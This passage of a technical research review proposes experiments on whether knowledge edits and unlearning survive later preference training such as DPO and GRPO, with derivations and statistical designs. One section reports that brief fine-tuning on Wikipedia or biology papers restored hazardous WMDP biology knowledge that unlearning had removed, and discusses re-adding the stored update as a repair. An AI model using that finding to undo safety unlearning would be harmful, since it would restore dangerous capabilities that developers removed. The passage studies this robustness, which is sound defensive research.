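Refusals were hardest to unlearn when the model had just learned them. Yu and colleagues call this the recency effect. They report one exception among their 15 combinations of model and method, but their results contain two, both with SimNPO on Qwen models. The training order also changed the side effects of unlearning. After gradient ascent on Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy on school maths rose by 6 points if the model had learned the refusals first, but fell by 23 points if it had learned them third.

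The starting probabilities do not fully explain these differences. For two of the Llama models, versions that began with nearly identical predictions on the forgotten and retained prompts still diverged during unlearning. So two models that perform similarly in a test before unlearning can still need different settings.

The theoretical argument uses linear regression with more weights than data points. Two models learn the same datasets in opposite orders, and each stage is penalised for moving far from the previous weights. This generally leaves a difference $\Delta_0$ between their final weights. Both models then run gradient ascent on the squared error for $k$ forget-set examples, whose inputs form the rows of a matrix $X$. With step size $\eta$, one step is

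$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \frac{2\eta}{k}X^{\top}(X\theta_{t-1}-y).$$

Subtracting one model's update from the other's cancels the labels $y$ and leaves

$$\Delta_t = \Big(I+\frac{2\eta}{k}X^{\top}X\Big)^{t}\Delta_0 .$$

Every part of the difference that affects predictions on the forget set grows exponentially. If the matrix $\frac{2\eta}{k}X^{\top}X$ has an eigenvalue of 0.01, the difference in that direction grows by a factor of 2.7 in 100 steps and 145 in 500. Yu and colleagues prove that predictions on a sufficiently large general test set also diverge exponentially. After enough steps, the two models can't both be close to the same retrained model.

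The proof depends on gradient ascent on a loss with no upper limit, which eventually drives both models to absurd predictions. It is less informative about short runs, or about NPO, whose gradient shrinks as forgetting proceeds. The experiments cover those cases, but only for *local* methods, which use nothing except gradients on the forget set, and not for methods with a retain loss, such as RMU or JensUn.

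In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues tested whether unlearning one answer extended to a paraphrase of it. For each of 40 unsafe prompts, they taught Llama-3.2-3B a refusal and two wordings of a compliant answer, in each of the six possible orders, then unlearned one of the compliant wordings. Both wordings became less likely than the refusal only in the two orders where the model had learned the target wording first. In the other four, only the target wording became less likely. A developer who tests only the unlearned wording could miss this difference.

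All this evidence concerns when a model learns the material, not whether unlearning comes before or after a preference stage, but it suggests that unlearning settings chosen for the model before DPO may not suit the model after DPO. The developer should therefore tune the number of steps and the learning rate on the model that will undergo unlearning.

### Re-applying an unlearning update

Developers who have unlearned a topic may be able to save the weight change and add it again. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) tested this with K-FADE, which searches for a weight change that suppresses the forget set with little effect on other text.

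Let $\mathcal L_F$ be a loss that rises as the model becomes less likely to produce the forget set. For a small weight change $\delta$, the KL divergence between the old and new outputs on the retain set is approximately $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}G\delta$, where $G$ is the Gauss–Newton matrix. The direction that raises $\mathcal L_F$ most for a given divergence is $G^{-1}\nabla\mathcal L_F$. K-FADE takes a few steps along

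$$(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla\mathcal L_F ,$$

where $\lambda$ is a small number that keeps the inversion stable.

The full matrix $G$ is far too large to store, so K-FADE approximates each layer's part with two much smaller matrices. One is the average of $kk^{\top}$ over the layer's inputs $k$. For the second MLP matrix, those inputs are the keys, so this average is ROME's $C$ up to scale. Both methods use its inverse to avoid directions that the model relies on for ordinary text.

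Eight K-FADE steps on Zephyr-7B-beta, four for biology and four for computer security, lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64% to 30%, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 58% to 57%. On answers to 30,000 ordinary instructions, the average KL divergence from the original model was 0.029 per token, compared with 0.053 for RMU. A later preference stage should therefore start closer to the original model after K-FADE than after RMU, although McKinney and colleagues don't run one.

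McKinney and colleagues restored nearly all the performance on WMDP biology that unlearning had removed, using 200 steps of supervised fine-tuning with eight examples per step. They trained on Wikipedia articles, harmless biology papers or a small part of the forget set. Wikipedia articles alone returned models unlearned with RMU and another method, ELM, to their original scores. K-FADE was more resistant to fine-tuning on the Wikipedia articles, but not on the biology papers.

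They then added the stored update to the fine-tuned model:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{tuned}} + (\theta_{\text{unlearned}}-\theta_{\text{base}}).$$

Re-applying the edit restored part of the unlearning, even in models fine-tuned on the forget set, and it worked better with K-FADE's update than with RMU's or ELM's. It needs no training data or further gradient computation.

Re-applying the update risks adding too much. In these tests, fine-tuning started from the unlearned model, whose weights already contained the update, so adding it again doubles it except where fine-tuning has removed it. Under the quadratic approximation, doubling a weight change quadruples the KL divergence it causes on ordinary text. The test measured accuracy on WMDP after the second addition, so the developer still needs to check general ability and the customer's own task. A smaller multiple of the update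 may be enough.

### Adding back an edit or computing it again

For a located edit, the developer can likewise add the stored matrix change or rerun the editing method. The two options differ in the toy memory from the discussion of mechanisms, where the edit adds 5 to a margin that would otherwise be −2, for a total of 3.

Suppose the preference stage erases half of the edit without changing the key. The edit still adds 2.5, and the margin is 0.5. Adding the full stored change again raises the margin to 5.5, well above its original value, and may affect neighbouring subjects more than before. Re-running ROME avoids this because its update is proportional to $v_* - Wk_*$, the gap between the target value and the value the layer currently returns. In this case, it adds only the missing half.

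When the key drifts instead, adding the stored edit again has a side effect. If the Space Needle's key turns by 60 degrees while the edited matrix stays the same, the margin again falls to 0.5. A second copy of the edit restores it to 3, but the matrix then adds 10 to the margin for any subject whose key matches the old one. Running ROME again instead writes the missing part for the new key.

Recomputing the edit is therefore usually safer than adding the stored change, though it takes longer. It also needs up-to-date statistics, because ROME's $C$ and AlphaEdit's projector $P$ come from keys in the earlier model, and a long preference stage may have changed those keys.

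### A guide to the choice

The recommendations below are based on the calculations and on evidence from other kinds of later training. They are starting points for testing and have not been established for DPO or GRPO.

| Situation | Procedure to try | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The developer controls every stage and needs to change a few facts | Preference stage, then edit | Preference scores and neighbouring facts after the edit |
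| The preference stage should teach the model to use the new fact | Edit, then preference stage, with the edited model as the reference | The new fact in freely written answers |
| A fact changes after the preference stage | Edit the current model | Preference scores before and after |
| A preference stage has weakened an earlier edit | Run the editing method again on the current model | Edit margin, neighbouring facts and preference scores |
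| The model must forget a topic before it generates answers for PPO or GRPO | Unlearn first with a method designed to last, such as ILU or JensUn, and unlearn again if knowledge returns | Multiple-choice and free-text questions on the topic after each stage |
| Customers fine-tune an unlearned model on the developer's servers | Re-add the stored update after each job, starting with a small multiple | The forgotten topic, general ability and the customer's task |
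| Other people will train the released weights | Edit or unlearn before release, since no later repair is possible | Survival after several kinds of trial fine-tuning before release |

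## Experiments that would tell the explanations apart

The protocol below is a proposal for a small laboratory, and nobody has run all of it. The numbers in its worked examples are invented unless they come from a named study.

The laboratory starts with an open model that has been through supervised fine-tuning but not yet through a preference stage. One candidate is Tülu, a series built on Llama-3.1-8B with separate checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning and after DPO. Zhou (2026) used these checkpoints in *Same Targets, Different Computation* for patching experiments similar to some proposed here. A model with 1 or 2 billion parameters would need less compute and be good enough for a first attempt. The laboratory writes 200 false facts from CounterFact into the model in one MEMIT batch. Editing one fact at a time, as Wen and Zhang mostly did, would require a separate DPO run for every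 fact.

### The arms

| Arm | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Untouched | No edit and no preference stage |
| Edit only | Edit |
| Preference only | DPO |
| Edit first | Edit, then DPO |
| Edit last | DPO, then edit |
| Supervised | Edit, then supervised fine-tuning with the same KL divergence as DPO |
| Random change | Random weight change of the same size as the edit, then DPO |

The first four arms show whether edits survive DPO and whether they make DPO less effective. Cheng and colleagues used the same four arms with supervised fine-tuning, and Li and colleagues used them with a GRPO reward that favoured the edited facts. The edit-last arm needs no extra training, because the laboratory can edit the finished preference-only model.

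The supervised arm tests whether DPO affects edits differently from ordinary fine-tuning or just moves the model less. The laboratory fine-tunes the edited model on the preferred answers from the same pairs, saves checkpoints often, and keeps the one whose KL divergence from the edited model is closest to that of the DPO model. It should measure the divergence on held-out helpfulness prompts, because matching the arms on the edited prompts would partly determine the result.

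The direction of the KL divergence matters too. Shenfeld and colleagues average over the starting model's answers, while the RLHF penalty averages over the trained model's. If the starting model gives two answers 50% each and the trained model gives them 99% and 1%, the first measure is 1.61 and the second is 0.64. Chen and colleagues note that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning minimise opposite directions of KL relative to the optimal policy, so two runs could easily match in one direction and differ in the other. The laboratory should choose one direction beforehand and report both.

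A second supervised run could use answers sampled from the finished DPO model. Shenfeld and colleagues found that supervised training on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL's trade-off between learning and forgetting. If the same holds here, whether the edits survive depends on which answers the model learns to give rather than on the training algorithm.

For the random change, let $\Delta$ be the edit's change to a matrix and $Q$ a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates vectors without changing their length. The laboratory adds $Q\Delta$ to the same layer. $Q\Delta$ has the same norm as the edit and responds to the same keys, but produces unrelated outputs. An entirely random matrix of equal norm would be a worse control, because it would also act on the common directions that MEMIT tries to avoid. If $Q\Delta$ harms DPO as much as the edit does, the size and location of the change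 explain the damage, rather than the new facts.

All DPO runs should have the same number of steps. If each run instead stopped at a fixed win rate, an edited model that learned slowly would train longer, and the extra steps could weaken its edits.

### The outcomes

| Outcome | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Edit survival | Share of working edits that still work after the later training |
| Edit margin | Its value before and after the later training, along with the probabilities of both answers |
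| Paraphrase success | Share of reworded prompts that favour the new answer |
| Forget accuracy | Accuracy on an unlearned topic, in multiple choice and free text |
| Retention of intrinsic facts | Share of matched, unedited facts that the model still gets right |
| Preference win rate | Share of held-out prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a fixed answer from another model |

Edit survival is one minus the Edit Flip Ratio of Cheng and colleagues. The laboratory should compare probabilities and also have the model answer every edited question in free text, because the EtCon results showed that the two measures can differ widely.

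Wen and Zhang compared 50 edited facts with 100 intrinsic ones, which the model learned in pretraining, but the edited answers started with much higher probabilities. A better-matched comparison would pair each edited fact with an unedited one about the same relation, such as another landmark's city, whose answer has a similar margin over a plausible wrong one. Neither set of facts should appear in the preference data.

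The margin must also use the same old answer in every arm. For the Space Needle, it should always compare "Paris" with "Seattle". Zhou at first compared each target with the model's most likely alternative, but that alternative depended on the prompt's wording and was the same in both conditions in only 2 of 468 paired cases. He then chose a common alternative for both conditions.

### Calculating the interaction

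Suppose the four main arms have these win rates.

| | Before DPO | After DPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the edit | 50% | 68% | 18 points |
| With the edit | 47% | 62% | 15 points |

The interaction is the difference between the gains:

$$I = (Y_{\text{edit first}} - Y_{\text{edit only}}) - (Y_{\text{preference only}} - Y_{\text{untouched}}) = 15 - 18 = -3 .$$

The edited model ends 6 points behind. Half of that gap existed before DPO, and the other half arose because DPO helped the edited model less.

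The same calculation works for other outcomes. In EtCon, GRPO raised reliability on the edited questions by 31.7 points after AlphaEdit and by 2.4 points without an edit, an interaction of 29.3 points. The starting scores were very different, but the interaction is also positive on the odds scale. GRPO multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.4 with the edit and by 1.9 without it.

An interaction of −3 points is hard to detect. With 1,000 independent prompts in each arm, the 95% margin of error is about 6 points, and reducing it to 3 would take about 4,000 prompts per arm. Using the same prompts in every arm reduces the number needed, because a difficult prompt is difficult for all four models. If the correlation between the arms' results is 0.5, half as many prompts give the same margin of error. The laboratory should calculate the interaction for each prompt and then average, to make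 use of this pairing.

### Sampling error and seeds

For edit survival, a Wilson interval is a good choice because it behaves sensibly with small samples and with shares close to 0 or 1. If a share $\hat p$ of $n$ edits survives, the 95% interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96 .$$

If 40 of 50 edits survive preference optimisation, the 95% confidence interval for the survival rate runs from about 67% to 89%. If 160 of 200 survive, it narrows to between 74% and 85%. A test of 50 edits is therefore enough to show that most edits survive, but not to distinguish a survival rate of 70% from one of 85%.

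Comparing two arms that use the same edits requires a paired test. For example, 160 of 200 edits might survive DPO and 146 might survive supervised fine-tuning.

| | Survives supervised fine-tuning | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Survives DPO | 136 | 24 |
| Fails after DPO | 10 | 30 |

McNemar's test uses only the 34 edits that survived one kind of training but not the other. If the two kinds were equally safe, each of these edits would be equally likely to survive either one, and a split at least as uneven as 24 to 10 would occur about 2% of the time. A test that ignored the pairing would give a p-value of about 0.10.

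Both calculations treat the edits as independent, but all 200 go through the same training run, and one unlucky run could damage many of them. The laboratory should repeat the experiment with at least five seeds, each with a different order of the preference data and a different set of edits. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* also averaged its results over several sets of edits.

In one experiment on Qwen3-4B, Zhou found that the effect varied widely across three seeds, at 3.1, 9.5 and 4.1. Zhou's 95% interval, from a bootstrap that resamples both seeds and prompts, is 3.1 to 9.5, but resampling three seeds can't show how a fourth might differ from all of them. A 95% t-interval on the three values runs from −3.0 to 14.1. All three seeds also gave a positive effect on a second model, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but more seeds would give a better estimate of the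 effect's size.

### Restoring weights and keys

Once DPO has weakened some edits, the laboratory can copy parts of the pre-DPO edited model into the final model and see which ones restore the new answers. Restoring the edited matrices tests for overwriting. To test for key drift, the laboratory runs the edited model on the same prompt, records the key at the subject's last token in every edited layer, and replaces the final model's keys with the recorded ones. Neither test requires further training.

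The two tests work best together. In the toy memory from the discussion of mechanisms, the edit adds 5 to a margin that would otherwise be −2. Suppose later training turns the key by 45 degrees, so that the edit adds only 3.5, and also changes the matrix, which lowers the margin by another 2 for either key.

| | Current key | Old key |
|---|---|---|
| Current matrix | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Restored matrix | 1.5 | 3.0 |

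Restoring either the matrix or the key brings "Paris" back, so an experimenter who restored only one would probably identify just one of the two causes.

If "Paris" doesn't return even with both restored, the edited layer's output is the same as it was before DPO, so the cause must be elsewhere in the network. Results from Wen and Zhang suggest this can happen. They edited layer 1 of GPT-2 XL and fine-tuned only the layers after a chosen threshold. Edits survived better as the threshold rose from 10 to 40, but they survived as well as intrinsic facts only at 40. Fine-tuning left the edited layer and its input unchanged, so the losses at lower thresholds can't be due to overwriting or key drift and must be due to changes in how the later layers processed the edited layer's output.

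Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found a related effect of post-training on questions such as whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Simple classifiers could detect the answer in the models' internal states, but the models' answers often did not reflect it. He exchanged states between checkpoints of two models. From the middle layers onward, states at the positions after the text carried the effect of post-training from one checkpoint to another, while states at the text itself did not. It would therefore make sense to test an edit by patching states at the end of the prompt as well as at the subject's name.

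In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) restored either weights or activations after unlearning with DPO and with gradient difference. Restoring the second MLP matrix in five neighbouring layers recovered almost none of the lost knowledge, while restoring neuron activations in the last few layers recovered most of it. They conclude that unlearning had mainly changed how the models retrieve knowledge. But activations from late layers of the original model may already contain the answer, in which case copying them would bring it back whichever part of the model unlearning had changed.

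*TULIP* (2026) raises a similar objection to activation patching in general. If the model that receives a patch already stores the fact, its later layers may supply the answer, so a successful patch doesn't prove that the patched state carried it. The preference-only arm is a control, because that model never learned that the Space Needle is in Paris. If old keys from the edited model make "Paris" more likely in that model too, the keys carry part of the answer and the test can't isolate key drift. This is a particular risk with MEMIT, because its later edited layers receive input that earlier edits have changed.

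The direction of patching also matters. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that states from a base model nearly always worked in its post-trained version, but states from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. The laboratory should therefore put old keys into the final model. If it put new keys into the edited model and "Paris" disappeared, the cause could be a general mismatch between the two models.

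Zhou's experiments show how to combine the tests. He joined the early layers of a base or instruction-tuned model to the late layers of either one, which gives four combinations. Across five pairs of models, replacing the base model's late layers with the tuned ones raised the score of the tuned model's preferred token by 0.76 when the early layers came from the base model and by 2.44 when they came from the tuned model. The difference between these increases, an interaction of 1.68, shows that the effect of the late changes depended heavily on the early ones. Zhou also patched each model's own states back into it as a check and got exactly the original output. The laboratory should run this check before relying on any other patch.

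Freezing layers during training changes the training itself. When Cheng and colleagues tested AlphaEdit edits in Llama-2, the edit success rate was 98% after they fine-tuned all the layers, but 66% after they trained only the edited layers. Freezing the edited layers also lost many edits, though not as many. They suggest that each layer changes more when fewer layers can adapt. Restoring the edited layers' weights after one ordinary run avoids this problem. As a control, the laboratory should restore the same number of unedited layers and measure how much of the preference training each restoration undoes.

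### Tests of the other explanations

To test whether spreading a fact over several layers helps it survive DPO, researchers can write the same facts into one layer, five neighbouring layers, or five layers far apart, with the same starting margins in all three versions. If the changes in different layers are partly independent, the margins of the spread-out edits should vary less after DPO, and fewer should fall below zero, though the average drop in margin could be the same. Researchers should also record the norm of each layer's change, because a one-layer edit needs a larger change in its matrix to reach the same margin.

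AlphaEdit may be vulnerable because it writes in directions that ordinary keys hardly use. If $\Delta_{\text{pref}}$ is the change that DPO makes to an edited matrix and $P$ is AlphaEdit's projector, the ratio $\lVert\Delta_{\text{pref}}P\rVert_F/\lVert\Delta_{\text{pref}}\rVert_F$ measures how much of the change falls in those directions. A value near zero would count strongly against this explanation. If the value is substantial, the next step is to repeat DPO with the projection that Cheng and colleagues proposed, extended to many edits. For a matrix $B$ whose columns form an orthonormal basis of the edited keys' directions, each update $U$ becomes

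$$U' = U\,(I - BB^{\top}) .$$

For AlphaEdit, $B$ should span the projected keys $Pk_*$, through which its edits act. The projection has to be applied to AdamW's final update, including weight decay. Because the projection also prevents ordinary overwriting, the prediction specific to this explanation is that it helps AlphaEdit's edits much more than MEMIT's, and that removing an equal number of random directions helps neither.

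Testing elasticity requires control over how much evidence the model has for the old answer. Ji and colleagues found that elasticity also appears with DPO and grows with the amount of pretraining, in models trained on 0.1 to 3 trillion tokens. But they varied the total amount of data, not the evidence for any particular fact. The laboratory could continue a model's pretraining on invented facts, some in 10 documents and others in 1,000, and then edit them all to the same margin before DPO.

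The analysis should compare the share of each edit's contribution that later training removes, as well as the fall in margin. Suppose the rest of the network favours the old answer by 2 for a rare fact and by 4 for a common one. To give the new answer a margin of 3, the edits must add 5 and 7. If later training removes 30% of each edit, the margins fall by 1.5 and 2.1, so the common fact loses more even without elasticity. Elasticity predicts that the share removed increases with the evidence for the old answer, and that the old answer, not a third one, gains most of the lost probability.

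If preference training and edits share directions in weight space, the laboratory should be able to predict which edits will weaken before DPO starts. Let $m_i$ be the margin of edit $i$, $\mathcal L$ the preference loss and $\eta$ the learning rate. A small gradient step changes the margin by approximately

$$-\eta\,\nabla m_i^{\top}\nabla\mathcal L .$$

This overlap has a sign, unlike the measure Uppaal and colleagues used for toxicity, so it can predict whether an edit will weaken or strengthen. It is also a sum over all the weights, so the laboratory can separate the contributions of the edited layers, the earlier layers and the later ones. The estimate may soon become inaccurate as the weights move, and with AdamW the optimiser's actual first update is a better choice than the gradient. If the overlap still predicts the final margins after controlling for their starting values, the explanation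 has considerable support.

After training, the laboratory can measure how far DPO reversed the edit. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) measured this after fine-tuning on unrelated data, in networks trained on logical clauses. It found that the fraction of the weight change parallel to the earlier erasure was close to 1, so the later training had mostly reversed it. In a large language model, the laboratory also needs to compare the length of the parallel part with the length of the edit. Suppose an edit has norm 1, DPO's change has norm 10, and the cosine between them is −0.1. Only 1% of the squared norm of DPO's change is parallel to the edit, but this parallel part has length 1 and the opposite direction, so it cancels the edit completely.

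### Changing the reference model and the labels

Two further experiments test the effect of the preference objective. The first runs DPO twice from the same edited model, once with the edited model as the reference and once with the pre-edit model. Half of the edited prompts should appear in the training data, each with two copies of the same answer pair, one preferring "Paris" to "Seattle" and the other the reverse. The combined DPO loss on the two copies is lowest when the trained model's edit margin equals the reference model's. In the earlier example, the margin should stay at 2.2 with the edited reference and move towards −4.6 with the pre-edit one. If the two runs also differed on the edited prompts left out of the training data, that would show that the effect had spread to them.

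For the second experiment, the laboratory randomly divides the edits into three groups. The preference data favour the new answer for the first group, favour the old answer for the second, and don't mention the third. The edited model is the reference throughout. Margins should rise in the first group and fall in the second. All three groups go through the same run, so differences between runs can't explain the result. However, the model might learn a general preference for true or false answers, which would also affect the third group. Comparing that group with the ordinary edit-first arm would show whether this had happened.

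### Adapting the design to unlearning

For unlearning, the laboratory can teach a model about TOFU's fictitious authors, then have it unlearn some of them before DPO. The laboratory also needs a retain-only model that never learned about the authors to be unlearned. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) describes a test that uses such a model to measure how much knowledge remains in the hidden states.

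The test patches hidden states into the full model, which still contains the knowledge about all the authors. It first uses states from the retain-only model, which lower the probability of the correct answer in layers where the full model encodes the knowledge. It ignores layers where these states have little effect, then repeats the procedure with states from the unlearned model. The knowledge is gone from a layer if the unlearned model's states lower the probability as much as the retain-only states did, and intact if they have no effect. The final score runs from 0 for intact knowledge to 1 for complete removal.

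The laboratory could run this test before and after DPO. Suppose retain-only states lower the log-probability of the answer by 4. Before DPO, states from the unlearned model lower it by 3, for a score of 0.75. After DPO, they lower it by only 1, for a score of 0.25. That would mean most of the knowledge was again recoverable from the hidden states, even if the model still refused to answer and its forget accuracy hadn't changed.

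### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Test | Predicted result | Ambiguous result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | Restore the edited matrices after DPO | Most lost edits return | Restoring the same number of unedited layers works as well |
| Key drift | Patch in the old keys | Lost edits return with the current matrices | The new answer also becomes more likely in the preference-only model |
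| Changes in later layers | Restore both matrices and keys | Edits remain lost | Other parts of the network may also favour the old answer more strongly |
| Facts spread over layers | Compare one-layer and many-layer edits with equal margins | Margins of many-layer edits vary less, and fewer edits fail | One-layer edits also had much larger norms |
| Unprotected directions | Remove the edit directions from DPO updates | AlphaEdit's edits benefit much more than MEMIT's | Both benefit equally, as overwriting also predicts |
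| Elasticity | Vary the pretraining evidence for the old answer | A larger share of the edit disappears when there is more evidence | Only the absolute loss of margin increases |
| Shared subspace | Measure the signed overlap before DPO | Edits with the most negative overlap weaken most | The same edits also started with the smallest margins |
| Pull of the reference model | Swap the reference | Margins on prompts in the data move towards the reference model's | Margins hardly move, perhaps because training was too short |
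| Reward conflict | Reverse the labels on edited prompts | Margins move in the direction of the labels | All three groups change by the same amount |

Some of these explanations can be true together. For example, a negative overlap in the edited layers would also be evidence of overwriting, and the same overlap in earlier layers could cause key drift.

The laboratory should first run a pilot to check that DPO improves the win rate in free generation and weakens enough edits to study. If 196 of 200 edits survive, the four failures are too few to distinguish between the explanations. Longer training or weaker edits would produce more failures, but the report should still include the result from the ordinary settings, because it may matter most to a developer.

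The main design needs four training runs per seed (preference only, edit first, supervised and random change), or 20 runs for five seeds. Restoring weights, patching keys and measuring overlap use these same models, so they should come next. Their results can show which of the remaining experiments are worth running. For example, if restoring the matrices brings back nearly every lost edit, testing the projected updates makes more sense than pretraining a model on invented facts.
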